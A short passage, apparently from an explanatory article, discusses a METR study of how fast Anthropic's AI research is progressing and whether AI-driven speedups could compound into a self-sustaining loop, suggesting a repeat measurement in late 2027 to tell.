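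That estimate is compatible with METR's. METR measured how fast Anthropic is moving, but whether the loop can sustain itself depends on how that speed changes as the models improve. If better AI tools double the pace once and the next improvements are correspondingly harder to find, progress will slow back towards the rate that growing compute can support.

Mother Jones quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. That extrapolation assumes that AI which speeds up AI research will lead to AI that speeds it up further. METR saw no significant bottleneck in compute, data or algorithms that would block further progress over the next 12 months, which gives the assumption some support. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it says it is not confident in its current view.

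Repeating the study would be more informative than further argument about the first one. If the loop sustains itself, Anthropic's pace in late 2027 should be well above twice the old rate, even after researchers subtract the effect of any faster growth in compute. If the pace is still about double, it is more likely that AI gave research a large but limited boost.
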